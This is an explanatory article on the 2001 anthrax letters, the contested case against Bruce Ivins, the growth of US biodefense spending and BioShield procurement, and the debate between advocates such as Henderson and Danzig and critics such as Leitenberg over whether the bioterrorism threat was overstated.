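# Bioterrorism warnings and the biodefense funding boom after 2001

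## The 2001 anthrax letters and the rise in biodefense spending

Bioterrorism is the use of germs or their toxins by individuals or groups other than states to kill or frighten people. Biodefense is the research, drugs, vaccines, detectors and planning meant to protect people against deliberate biological attack. Biodefense was a small field in the United States until the autumn of 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators and five people died. Within two years the federal government was spending billions of dollars a year on it.

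Scientists, officials and companies have argued since then over whether the danger justified the money. Critics say that experts, agencies and contractors overstated the threat, and that some of them benefited from the response as they did so. Defenders say that the threat was real and that much of the research also helped against natural disease. The argument has returned with warnings that artificial intelligence could help people make biological weapons.

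### The letters

The sender mailed the letters in two batches. The first two, postmarked September 18, 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington, went to the NBC News anchor Tom Brokaw and the editor of the New York Post. Two more, postmarked October 9, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. In the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the government's public account of its case, prosecutors infer that at least one other envelope, never recovered, went to the offices of the publisher American Media in Boca Raton, Florida. Each of the four surviving notes bore the date of the September attacks and read as if an Islamist extremist had written it.

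Twenty-two people fell ill with anthrax. Eleven had breathed in spores, and five of those died: a photo editor in Florida, two postal workers at the Brentwood sorting center in Washington, a hospital employee in New York, and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut who probably caught the disease from mail that one of the letters had contaminated in transit. The other eleven had the skin form and survived.

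Doctors were slow to recognize the anthrax cases, and some blamed spider bites. The first confirmed diagnosis came on October 4, more than two weeks after the first mailing. By then nine people had the disease, according to Leonard Cole, a scholar of bioterrorism who reviewed the decade's biodefense record for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

The attacks also disrupted life for people who never fell ill. Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and commercial mailrooms, and tests found them in seven of 26 buildings on Capitol Hill. Brentwood stayed shut until December 2003. The sorting center near Trenton, New Jersey, which had handled all four recovered letters, did not reopen until March 2005. The two sites held back more than 1.8 million pieces of mail. Laboratories tested over 120,000 samples in three months, and the cleanup on Capitol Hill alone cost the Environmental Protection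 Agency $27 million. The Department of Justice says 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, while the Combating Terrorism Center says at least 30,000 did. Few people died, but the damage to ordinary business was very large, which is one reason people could draw opposite lessons from the attacks.

### The case against Bruce Ivins

The FBI and the Postal Inspection Service spent seven years and more than 600,000 working hours on the investigation. At first they did not know whether they were looking for a foreign state, a terrorist group or one person. Agents also searched business records and stock-market filings for companies with a financial reason to stage an attack, and eventually ruled out almost everyone these early searches turned up. For a time, suspicion fell publicly on Steven Hatfill, a former Army laboratory researcher. The Justice Department later cleared him because he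 had never had access to the rooms that held the anthrax in question.

The mailed spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and sent to the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID), the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Genetic tests developed for the case identified a few distinctive mutations in the spores. In 2007 investigators matched these mutations to a single batch at USAMRIID, held in a flask and labeled RMR-1029. Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked in anthrax vaccine research for more than twenty years, had made and kept the batch.

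The rest of the case was circumstantial. Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was not his habit at other times, and he gave investigators no convincing reason. The envelopes came from a batch sent to post offices in Maryland and Virginia, including his own. Investigators also cited his history of sending mail under false names from distant towns, his serious mental illness, and samples he had submitted that they considered questionable. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when he died by suicide in July 2008, and the case never went to trial. The Department closed it in February 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

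The alleged motive links the case to the later argument about money. According to the Department, Ivins's career was in trouble by the summer of 2001. The military's anthrax vaccine was failing its potency standard, critics blamed it for the illnesses that veterans called Gulf War syndrome, and his managers were considering moving him to another disease. One of them remembered him saying, "I am an anthrax researcher! This is what I do." Prosecutors wrote that his program was "suddenly rejuvenated" after the letters, and within months regulators approved the vaccine although it had not met the original standard. The Washington Times (2008) reported law enforcement officials' theory that he wanted to show how much his vaccine mattered, but cautioned that nobody would ever know the motive for sure. A rescued vaccine program would have brought attention and funding, but the Department did not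 include personal profit in the motive it set out.

The scientific evidence in the case is weaker than prosecutors first suggested. In the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested, a committee of scientists concluded that the results were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask, but that the science alone could not settle where the spores came from. A genetic match like this is strong evidence only if the mutations are unlikely to arise twice and investigators collected the comparison samples consistently. The committee had doubts about both. The same mutations might have appeared independently in another culture of the strain, a possibility nobody had rigorously explored. The instructions to laboratories for preparing their samples were also imprecise, so the absence of the mutations from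 a sample was weaker evidence than investigators supposed.

The committee also disagreed with prosecutors' argument that very few researchers in the country could have prepared the spores. It found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill or time the work had taken. Its finding therefore does not support citing the letters as proof either that such an attack is easy or that it takes a rare expert.

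According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the committee saw no classified material and offered no view on anyone's guilt. It asked for a fuller review of samples from an overseas site, which had given inconsistent traces of the Ames strain. The FBI replied, in the Department of Justice's *FBI and Justice Department Response to NAS Review of Scientific Approaches*, that "the totality of the investigative process" had decided the matter and that science alone rarely solves a case.

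Congress's Government Accountability Office reviewed the genetic tests again in *Anthrax* (2014). It found them generally valid but faulted the FBI for attaching no measure of uncertainty to the results, and it took no position on the FBI's conclusion. According to PBS Frontline's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014), an FBI team proposed experiments in 2007 to check whether the mutations were unique to the flask, but nobody ran them. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*, Rush Holt, a congressman from the part of New Jersey where the letters were mailed, doubted that the evidence would stand up in court.

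None of this clears Ivins. The scientific reviewers did not assess the evidence about the late hours, the envelopes and the false names, because nobody had asked them to. But no court has tested the official conclusion that he sent the letters, and the scientific link is weaker than prosecutors claimed. If that conclusion is right, the worst bioterror attack in American history came from inside the biodefense program, which the country then made many times larger in response.

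### The money

Experts were warning of an attack before the anthrax letters, and the government was already funding biodefense, though modestly. In *Secret Agents*, Drexler (2002) recalls that many terrorism experts thought an attack was only a matter of time. By September 2001, the government kept a reserve of emergency medicines that it had not yet used.

The change shows most clearly in the budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that received most of the new research money. The figures below come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), a reply to more than 750 microbiologists who had complained that biodefense was diverting money from other research. The shares are calculated from the agency's numbers, and its totals exclude contributions to the Global Fund against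 AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefense budget ($ million) | Share of NIAID's total |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 2% |
| 2001 | 42 | 2% |
| 2002 | 187 | 8% |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 32% |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 39% |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 39% |
| 2006 (estimate) | 1,664 | 38% |

Federal fiscal years begin in October, so fiscal 2001 had already ended when doctors confirmed the first anthrax case. Biodefense funding grew almost twenty-eightfold from fiscal 2001 to 2003, and by 2005 it was fifty times its 2000 level.

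The 2003 figure leaves out $371 million for laboratory buildings, which was in a separate NIH account that year and moved into biodefense research the next. Including the buildings brings the 2003 total to $1,533 million and reduces the apparent 38 percent increase in 2004 to about 4 percent. Most of the rise therefore happened in a single budget year, and spending then leveled off.

The Bush administration had decided to spend the money before it was certain that NIH would receive it. According to NIAID, the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security were also candidates. From February 2002, NIAID convened panels of researchers from universities, industry and government to help draft its research plans. This is normal practice for a science agency, but it also meant that people from the fields and companies in line for the money helped decide what it should pay for.

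Other published figures for these years do not match the table. Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath* gives NIAID's biodefense funding as $270 million in 2002 and $1.75 billion in 2003, and the Combating Terrorism Center gives $200 million for 2001, nearly five times the agency's own number. NIAID was facing criticism when it published its series, but the series is probably more reliable because it comes from the agency's own accounting and includes notes on what it leaves out.

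Funding in later years is harder to compare with the earlier figures. The Combating Terrorism Center put NIAID's average biodefense funding at $1.6 billion a year from 2004 to 2011, so the plateau lasted. NIAID's budget request for fiscal 2026 describes a broader program area, "Biodefense and Emerging Infectious Diseases", and a figure for that area would not continue the old series. For scale, the institute's whole budget was $6.5 billion in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Federal Science and Public Health Funding Page*, and the president has proposed $4.75 billion for 2027.

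By this time, much of the money went through the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Congress created in 2006 to support drugs and vaccines through the expensive later stages of development. Its funding rose from $745 million in 2022 to $1,015 million in 2024 and 2025, according to the *FY2026 Appropriations Request* (2025) from the Alliance for Biosecurity, an advocacy group asking for more funding. *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, puts BARDA's funding at about $1.8 billion a year at 2026 levels. The larger figure probably includes money for buying products as well as developing them.

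Officials consider even this far too little. ASPR (2026), the health department's preparedness office, which includes BARDA, estimates that the country needs $66.9 billion for countermeasures over fiscal years 2025 to 2029. It expects a $33.5 billion shortfall if funding stays at the level proposed for 2026. The office acknowledges that its estimate does not account for competing priorities, and it would itself receive the largest share of the money.

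Published totals for federal biodefense spending vary widely, with little explanation. Scientific American reported $41 billion in 2008, counting spending by seven departments and agencies since 2002. Another total, almost $50 billion, starts with the 2001 attacks and includes research, drugs, protective equipment, disease surveillance, and aid to states and hospitals. The Combating Terrorism Center's total of about $60 billion covers spending up to 2011. Much of the gap between the lowest and highest totals comes from the different periods they cover. The government proposed spending $6.4 billion on biodefense in fiscal 2012, and three more years at roughly that rate would raise $41 billion to $60 billion.

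The spending total depends more on what counts as biodefense than on the dates chosen. Budget analysts Crystal Franco and Tara Kirk Sell found that only a tenth of that $6.4 billion was exclusively for civilian biodefense. The rest went to projects that also had other aims, such as public health or general science. A report in *Nature*, cited by the Combating Terrorism Center, puts the purely biodefense part of the $60 billion at about $12 billion. Either figure can therefore be correct for the same decade, depending on the definition. NIAID's budget line also seems to include some projects with other aims, because at the average the center gives, it totals about $14 billion from 2002 to 2011, more than all the spending classed as purely biodefense.

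### How a product reaches the stockpile

Research grants alone do not make medicines available, and companies had little reason to develop a drug for a disease that almost nobody catches. Congress tried to give them an incentive in 2004 with the Project BioShield law, which passed the Senate 99–0 and the House 414–2. Congress promised about $5.6 billion over ten years to buy medical countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and tests for use in a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear emergency.

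Before BioShield money can buy a countermeasure against a particular agent, the Department of Homeland Security must issue a material threat determination, which is a finding that the agent threatens the American population seriously enough to affect national security. The Department of Health and Human Services then decides whether a countermeasure is necessary to protect public health, and whether a suitable one already exists. If one is needed and none exists, the two departments ask the president to approve a call for a new product. They tell possible makers what the product has to do and commit to recommending that the BioShield fund pay for it.

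A company can then offer a product that the Food and Drug Administration has approved or that looks reasonably likely to win approval within eight years. The two departments and the White House budget office recommend the purchase, and the president must approve this too before the health department signs a contract. The company then makes the doses and delivers them to the Strategic National Stockpile, the government's emergency reserve of medicines and medical supplies.

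The government buys some biodefense products before they are approved, an unusual practice that stems from the difficulty of testing them in people. Researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to smallpox to see whether a drug works, so regulators accept evidence from animals instead. In a declared emergency, the government may also release a product that regulators have not yet approved. Companies still bear much of the risk. The government canceled the first BioShield contract, worth $877 million, for missed deadlines after paying the company little of that amount.

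Sales of a blood pressure drug depend on how many people have high blood pressure, and many separate buyers, from hospitals to insurers, judge for themselves what it is worth. Hardly anyone has inhalational anthrax in a normal year, so demand for a treatment depends on whether officials judge the agent a material threat and how many people the government wants to be able to treat. If they decide the agent is not a material threat, the product has no BioShield market, however good it is. If they decide it is, the order can be enormous. In the autumn of 2001, by Drexler's account, the country had between 7.5 and 15 million doses of smallpox vaccine, and the health secretary negotiated a plan for 286 million, enough for every American. Nobody had caught smallpox, but officials had come to see it as a greater danger.

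A company in this position has an obvious interest in how officials see the threat, as do the scientists who advise both the company and the government. That interest does not show that anyone distorted an assessment. Relying on one customer is also risky, because the government can change its mind, hold down the price or stop buying. Manufacturers have often regarded it as an uncertain customer that offers low profits. When the ten-year BioShield fund ended, Congress began approving the money one year at a time. Tom Daschle, whose Senate office had opened one of the letters in October 2001, argued in 2018 that yearly funding left firms too unsure of their only buyer to invest.

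## The case that bioterrorism was a grave danger worth the money

The argument for a large biodefense program predates the program. Henderson (1999) made it in *The Looming Threat of Bioterrorism*, published in *Science* when the health department had $133 million for the year to prepare for biological and chemical attacks. D. A. Henderson had led the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate smallpox and by then worked at a center for civilian biodefense at Johns Hopkins University. Two physicians there, Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby, made the same argument.

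Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, extended the argument after the anthrax letters. *World at Risk* (2008) later presented an official version. It came from the Commission on the Prevention of WMD (weapons of mass destruction) Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress had set up and former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent led.

These advocates disagreed on some points but made the same basic argument. The Soviet Union had shown that a determined program could turn disease into a weapon of mass killing, and biotechnology was giving more people the relevant skills. An attacker who succeeded once could strike again. Developing vaccines and training doctors takes years, so a government that waited for proof of someone's intent would start preparing too late.

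### The Soviet program

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons but secretly expanded its work on them. Henderson wrote that one part of the program had employed 60,000 people in laboratories across at least eight cities. The commission put the whole workforce at more than 50,000. Much of what Henderson reported came from defectors, especially Ken Alibek, a former senior manager of the program. Alibek later had business interests in biodefense, as did Danzig.

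The Soviet program mattered because skeptics doubted that germs made useful weapons, and the Soviet military had evidently thought them predictable enough to build. Richard Clarke, then the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, summarized the skeptics' objections in *Finding the right balance against bioterrorism* (1999): biological weapons were too unpredictable, and the only big program had ended with the Soviet Union. Henderson worried about what had become of that program's staff. According to Henderson's *Bioterrorism as a Public Health Threat*, a visitor to one of its largest laboratories in 1997 found it half empty, with a handful of guards who had not been paid for months, and nobody could say where the scientists had gone.

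A state program that employs tens of thousands of people for two decades is poor evidence of what a small group can do, so the advocates had to explain how terrorists could acquire similar abilities. Graham and Talent (2008) conceded in their Senate testimony, *Statement of Senator Bob Graham, Chairman, and Senator Jim Talent, Vice-Chairman*, that no terrorist group could then carry out a biological attack with mass casualties. But they argued that a group could acquire the ability quickly by hiring experts from a national program, and that the country should worry less about terrorists becoming biologists than about biologists becoming terrorists. If the official conclusion about Bruce Ivins is right, the anthrax letters were the work of such a biologist, although they fell far short of causing mass casualties.

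Danzig's second lesson from the Soviet case was about secrecy. According to *A Policymaker's Guide to Bioterrorism and What to Do About It* (Danzig, 2009), the program went unnoticed for almost two decades, until a defector revealed it. After a religious sect in Oregon infected hundreds of people with salmonella in 1984, officials blamed natural causes for more than a year, again until a defector talked. Hearing nothing about a plot is therefore weak reassurance. But the record also includes overestimates. In 1999, Henderson wrote that Iraq's biological weapons capability "remains intact". Ten years later, Danzig listed Iraq as a program that American intelligence had first understood poorly and then grossly overestimated, partly because it believed a defector who made things up.

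### Falling barriers

Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, conspicuous facilities, so governments can slow their spread by guarding the materials. Danzig argued that biological weapons can't be controlled this way. Dangerous organisms occur in nature and in laboratories worldwide, and universities and drug companies use much of the same equipment a weapons program would need. The skills were spreading through ordinary teaching and commerce. Graham and Talent added that the only sure way to prevent misuse would be to stifle biology's medical benefits too, which they thought unrealistic.

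The advocates differed on how low the barriers already were. O'Toole told ProPublica in 2008 that producing a biological weapon was "a lot easier than putting together an internal-combustion engine." Alibek also stressed how easy it was, according to *The demon in the freezer?*, an article in the Columbia University magazine *21stC*. Henderson, however, thought that few who tried would obtain the most dangerous agents in a usable form, and that the work was beyond an average laboratory. Danzig warned against confusing general knowledge with the ability to make an effective weapon. He expected most terrorist groups to stay with explosives, because they dislike risk and copy what has already worked.

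Henderson and Danzig made a more defensible version of the argument. They needed to show only that a few people could carry out a mass attack and that the number was growing, not that such attacks were easy. But the evidence for growth was mostly indirect. It came from increases in courses, equipment and published research rather than from a count of people capable of an attack, and their number may have been very small even if it was rising.

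### Danzig's "reload" argument

Danzig's most original point, in *Catastrophic Bioterrorism* (2003), was that a bioterrorist could attack again soon after a first attack, an ability he called "reload". The September 11 hijackers could not soon repeat what they had done, he wrote, because they had used up both surprise and trained pilots who were willing to die. Passengers on the fourth plane fought back, and the government grounded the airlines. Someone with a stock of a biological agent would face neither problem. Doctors might need days to recognize the attack, the attacker could be in another city by then, and the authorities would have little means of stopping a second attack even if they expected one.

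Danzig thought repeated biological attacks would change the politics of terrorism as well as the number of victims. Terrorists with a political aim want to show that a government cannot protect its people. An ordinary attack ends within hours, and the country starts to recover. He put even a single nuclear explosion in this class, since a terrorist group would be unlikely to have a second bomb. Repeated biological attacks would be different because disaster plans rely on help from elsewhere, but a city that feared being next would keep its medicines and staff at home. At worst, the country would run out of capacity to respond while the attacker could still strike.

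Danzig wanted officials to plan for a campaign of attacks and to appoint a standing team of 50 to 100 experts in advance, because there might be no pause to organize one. Federal planners adopted the idea. In one of their scenarios, which the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism reprinted, an attacker hits three cities and then two more two weeks later.

The anthrax letters partly support Danzig's argument. The sender mailed the second pair after doctors had confirmed the first case, so the alarm did not deter another attack. But Danzig was describing someone who could repeatedly replenish a supply large enough to kill thousands in each attack. His argument shows why such a person would be more dangerous than an estimate based on a single attack suggests, but it gives no reason to think that such a person is likely to appear.

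### Why the advocates would not wait

Henderson estimated that the United States had 5 to 7 million doses of smallpox vaccine in 1999, and no company still made it. New York City alone had vaccinated 6 million people in about a week in 1947, after eight cases. Henderson judged that substantial new supplies would take at least 36 months to arrive once an outbreak had begun.

Trained people were as scarce as vaccine. Federal exercises in the 1990s prepared police and fire crews for explosions and chemical releases, which happen in a known place and are obvious at once. After a biological attack, patients would turn up days later in emergency rooms across a region, and their doctors would never have seen the disease. The doctors who blamed spider bites in 2001 proved Henderson right about this. Russell (1997), in *Biologic terrorism*, had already pointed out that treatment after an attack saves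 many lives only if it comes fast, which requires planning and training beforehand.

The argument for buying vaccines in advance holds up well because it does not depend on how skilled terrorists are thought to be. If a vaccine takes three years to produce and the warning of an attack is shorter than that, the government must either pay for the vaccine before it has proof of a threat or go without it. The argument is weaker for medicines already on sale, such as the antibiotics that people took as a precaution in the autumn of 2001. It also does not settle how many vaccines the government should buy, or against how many diseases.

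Henderson himself asked for fairly modest measures. He wanted better smallpox and anthrax vaccines, and a permanent staff of public health specialists in states and cities, who would handle natural outbreaks in the meantime.

### Reasoning from vulnerability and reasoning from known enemies

Advocates of biodefense spending mostly reasoned from the country's weaknesses rather than from its enemies. They focused on what an attack would do to an unvaccinated population, whoever carried it out, more than on which groups wanted to use disease as a weapon and what each could do. According to Siegrist, in *The Threat of Biological Attack*, an attack requires a vulnerable target, a person or group with the capability, and the intent to use it. He thought the government was already doing much of what it could about capability and intent, so reducing vulnerability would bring the highest return.

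Danzig called a known enemy a "threat" and a lasting vulnerability a "risk." Al-Qaeda was a threat, and such threats usually end. He cited a count by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, of 648 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006, of which 268 had ended for good. But another group, or even one person, could still exploit the vulnerability. In 2004 President Bush said on television that the war on terror had no end, and the next day he told an audience that the country would win it. Danzig thought the first statement was true of the means of terror and the second was true of al-Qaeda.

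The two approaches lead to different budgets from the same facts. Graham and Talent, for example, conceded that no terrorist group was yet capable of a mass attack. An official who reasons from known enemies would see that as grounds for spending less, while one who reasons from vulnerability would see time to prepare and would add that the next attacker may not be a known enemy. Danzig's example was the Unabomber, a former mathematics professor who sent bombs for 18 years before he was caught. Danzig suggested that a biologist with the same grievances would choose a biological weapon.

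Reasoning from vulnerability protects against unknown attackers, and it suits a danger that intelligence agencies have repeatedly missed. But it also means that almost nothing learned about actual terrorists could count against the spending. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a later critique, similarly criticizes policymakers for presenting bioterrorism as imminent with little analysis of who the attackers might be. A country is also vulnerable to a great many things. Danzig tried to focus the spending by having every agency prepare for the same four cases, with a committee to revise the list. This would have guided what the money was spent on, but it would not have limited how much was spent.

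### Pricing the insurance

Paying for protection against an attack that may never come is a form of insurance. In *The economic impact of a bioterrorist attack*, Kaufmann and colleagues (1997) defined the fair premium for it as the reduction in the probability of a loss multiplied by the value of the loss that preparation could avoid. They started from a 1-in-100 chance of an attack each year, which they described as illustrative and not an official estimate.

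A simpler version shows how much depends on the inputs, all of which are invented here. Suppose that an attack would kill 100,000 people, that defenses would save 20 percent of them, that a life is worth $10 million, and that the program costs $5 billion a year. In an attack the program saves 20,000 lives, worth $200 billion. It breaks even when the yearly probability of attack, multiplied by $200 billion, equals $5 billion:

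$5 billion ÷ (100,000 × 0.20 × $10 million) = 0.025

That is 2.5 percent a year, or one attack every 40 years on average. The program is worth its cost only if the probability is higher than that; otherwise the money would do more good elsewhere. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Break-even if ten times smaller | Break-even if ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths without defenses | 100,000 | 25% a year | 0.25% a year |
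| Share of those deaths prevented | 20% | 25% a year | Impossible; 0.5% a year if defenses saved everyone |
| Value of a life | $10 million | 25% a year | 0.25% a year |
| Yearly cost | $5 billion | 0.25% a year | 25% a year |

Errors in two inputs multiply. If an attack killed 10,000 people and the program prevented only 2 percent of those deaths, there would have to be two and a half attacks every year for the program to be worth its cost. If an attack killed a million people and the program cost $500 million, one attack in 4,000 years would be enough.

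Danzig's reload argument raises the possible death toll. If an attacker struck five cities instead of one, killing 100,000 people in each, the break-even probability of such a campaign would fall to 0.5 percent a year. The calculation also leaves out economic damage, which can far exceed the value of the lives lost in a small attack. The commission quoted Leonard Cole's estimate that the anthrax letters cost more than $6 billion.

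The sum also treats the program as a single purchase, when some parts may save far more per dollar than others. Several supporters of biodefense thought the government was buying the wrong mixture. Danzig (2008), in *Preparing for Catastrophic Bioterrorism*, called the whole program "an agglomeration of tactics presented as a strategy." Sherman (2007), in *Avoiding the Plague*, a study for a defense policy institute, counted about $8 billion in federal spending for 2007, of which only $146 million went to nonmilitary efforts to prevent terrorists from acquiring weapons. He wanted $1 billion to $5 billion a year more for biodefense overall, but he also found considerable waste and suspected that the expansion of laboratories was excessive and might be dangerous. The commission also worried about laboratory security. Government investigators had visited five American laboratories licensed for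 the most dangerous organisms and found that two had no more than four of the 15 safeguards they checked for.

### The missing numbers

An obvious objection to the insurance argument is that nobody had measured the probability of a mass attack or its death toll. Estimates of the toll came from scenarios. About 13,200 people die in the federal scenario that the commission reprinted. With the other invented inputs unchanged, the program would then break even if the probability of an attack were 19 percent a year. Dark Winter, a 2001 war game that O'Toole helped write, ended with about a million deaths, which would lower the break-even probability to 0.25 percent. An official could therefore make the same program look wasteful or cheap by choosing between two scenarios that were written to test preparedness, not to predict anything.

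The probability can't be pinned down from history either. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents worldwide from 1972 to 2014, about one a year. Only the anthrax letters killed anyone, and no incident came close to 100,000 deaths. If the chance of an attack on that scale had been 2.5 percent in each of those 43 years, the chance of seeing none would still have been about one in three. At 0.1 percent a year, it would have been about 96 percent. The absence of such an attack therefore favors the lower figure by a factor of roughly three, which is too little to settle a disagreement between people whose initial estimates were far apart.

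Danzig accepted that no sound calculation was possible, but said that uncertainty about when an attack would come did not make one improbable. He doubted that past frequency was a good guide. Hijacking airplanes and kidnapping diplomats had little precedent until someone succeeded, and then others copied them. He expected bioterrorism to spread more slowly because it is technically harder, but thought it was more likely than not to arrive. The commission gave a date, judging that terrorists would probably use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013.

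Brian Finlay of the Stimson Center, a research institute that works on weapons proliferation, told ProPublica that scientists, if they were candid, would call the threat of a terrorist biological weapon "vastly overblown". He still supported the spending, because he thought an attack would be so catastrophic that a government had a duty to invest against even a remote chance of one.

Danzig's reply is a good answer to anyone who treats an unmeasured danger as negligible, and Finlay's shows that a person can reject the alarm and still want a defense. Neither reply establishes how much a government should spend. If the yearly chance of the hypothetical attack were 0.25 percent, which many people would call remote, the same defenses would be worth buying at $500 million a year, but at $5 billion they would cost ten times the value of the lives they would be expected to save.

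## The case that the danger was overstated

Milton Leitenberg, a University of Maryland scholar who had written about biological weapons for nearly forty years, made the fullest case against the warnings in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), a monograph for the US Army War College. He began with two claims from January 2005. Bill Frist, a doctor and the Senate majority leader, had called biology the greatest existential threat in the world and said an attack was "inevitable" within ten years. Tara O'Toole had called bioterrorism one of the most pressing problems on the planet.

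Leitenberg answered by comparing death counts. Malaria, tuberculosis and AIDS were killing about five million people a year, and diarrheal diseases another 3.5 million. Ordinary influenza killed about 36,000 Americans in an average year, while bioterrorism had killed five Americans in total.

Death counts are weak evidence against the risk of a rare catastrophe that has not happened yet. Leitenberg partly accepted this, agreeing that a terrorist attack could be improbable and still do enormous harm, though only with a very high-quality product spread under ideal conditions. His comparison with pandemic influenza is harder to dismiss, because a new pandemic was also a future danger, and forecasters could draw on the record of three in the twentieth century. Yet the National Institutes of Health was due to spend $120 million on influenza in fiscal 2006 and $1.76 billion on biodefense.

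### Spending without a threat assessment

According to the monograph's foreword, Congress had appropriated almost $30 billion in four years with virtually no threat analysis. Leitenberg used the term to mean an assessment of what particular groups want and are able to do. In 1999 the Government Accountability Office found that nobody in the government had prepared such an assessment for biological and chemical terrorism, and it reported no change over the next several years.

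He compared the problem with ordinary military intelligence. Analysts sometimes misjudged a Soviet tank, but they were assessing a real weapon. People who assessed bioterrorism rarely had even a named group in mind, so they relied on worst-case assumptions and on abilities they expected somebody to have later.

Gerald Epstein, a biosecurity analyst, gave Congress the defenders' answer in February 2005. He said that because defenses take years to build, the details of the current threat matter less than the spread of biotechnology, which would "inevitably" bring weapons within reach of people who wanted them. Leitenberg replied that "inevitably" is a longer time than "several" years. Epstein's reasoning works for a vaccine that takes years to develop, but it still depends on how quickly terrorists' abilities are growing, and the advocates had little evidence about that.

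In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security eventually produced a formal assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents by multiplying the estimated likelihood of an attack with each by the attack's projected consequences. Leitenberg (2009), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism*, objected that the likelihoods were largely experts' subjective judgments. He doubted that intelligence agencies had much to contribute, because few if any terrorist groups were running programs for them to watch. A National Academies committee also criticized the model, but it wanted the model to assume an intelligent attacker who adapts to defenses. Leitenberg thought this would take the model even further from any known terrorist. The committee's approach makes sense for finding weak points in a defense, but it can't show how likely an attack is, which was what Leitenberg wanted to know.

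### How easy officials made it sound

In June 2005, Frist told an audience at Harvard Medical School that "a few technicians of middling skill" with a few thousand dollars' worth of equipment could mount a major biological attack. A Pentagon advisory board had written in 1997 that biological weapons were relatively easy to obtain. In the late 1990s, Danzig wrote that a very small amount of anthrax could, in the right conditions, kill hundreds of thousands of people in a city. Leitenberg estimated that about fifty times as much would kill between zero and 95,000 people.

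He objected that these accounts treated several hard tasks as one easy one. An attacker has to obtain a suitable organism, handle and grow it properly, keep it potent and then spread it effectively, and can fail at any stage. Written instructions do not give someone the skill to carry them out.

Leitenberg's most detailed example was Atlantic Storm, a January 2005 exercise run by O'Toole's Center for Biosecurity at the University of Pittsburgh. Former ministers and other senior figures played heads of government responding to a smallpox attack by an al-Qaeda splinter group. The organizers did not tell them how the terrorists had supposedly obtained and prepared the virus, and Leitenberg considered that part of the scenario close to impossible. A former director of a Western biodefense laboratory told him that just one of the necessary steps would take five years for experienced microbiologists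 who were new to that kind of work. A less competent group would need at least ten years and might never succeed.

Even Ken Alibek, the Soviet defector whose testimony had done much to establish the threat, said he could not understand why people wrote scenarios around smallpox in that form. His own program had not wanted to make it and had not been able to.

O'Toole and Randall Larsen, a retired Air Force colonel who had helped create the exercise, defended it by citing a secret Pentagon project from the late 1990s. O'Toole said that about four people, only one of them with any training in biology, had bought ordinary equipment and made a harmless stand-in for anthrax. According to Leitenberg, the team on site had eight to ten members, many with postgraduate degrees, and four or five experienced weapons specialists checked their work. The Pentagon wanted the team to succeed, so it had picked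 people with all the necessary skills. It was testing whether its sensors could detect a hidden site, not what amateurs could do.

An exercise can fairly test the response without predicting the attack, but O'Toole also defended the Atlantic Storm scenario as plausible, calling it "very conservative" and telling the press it was not science fiction. Her center later ran the exercise for 28 of the 34 members of a congressional homeland security committee. Two of its European advisers had suggested an influenza pandemic instead, which would have tested many of the same decisions without requiring a terrorist, but the organizers rejected the idea.

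Not every advocate made bioterrorism sound this easy. Leitenberg's criticism is much stronger against the public version of the warning than against the more careful versions that Henderson and Danzig gave.

### States and terrorists

Leitenberg thought the word "bioterrorism" was part of the problem, because once officials applied it to every possible use of biological weapons, they could easily credit terrorists with abilities that only governments had shown. Advocates cited the Soviet program as proof that mass killing with disease was possible, and he agreed that a state could do it.

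Leitenberg's earlier book, *The Problem of Biological Weapons* (2004), called the spread of state programs the most serious long-term threat. Alan Pearson explained the reasoning in "Bioweapons" (2005), a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*. More state programs would weaken the international taboo, spread the weapons more widely and make both governments and terrorists more likely to use them. Leitenberg blamed the United States in particular for blocking a system to verify compliance with the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons.

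Leitenberg thought that officials had exaggerated the number of state biological weapons programs. The American government said there had been four in 1972, ten by 1989 and thirteen by July 2001. It removed South Africa from its list in the mid-1990s, and Libya, Iraq and Cuba after 2001. A senior intelligence official told Leitenberg in 2008 that the figure was six.

Some of the fall in the count after 2001 came from correcting mistakes. Iraq had shut its program down by 1995, years before the count of thirteen, and American and British teams in Libya in 2003 concluded that it had never had one. The earlier totals had been too high, and by 2009 Leitenberg thought the true number had probably stayed roughly the same all along, though officials and analysts had for years cited its supposed growth as a reason for alarm.

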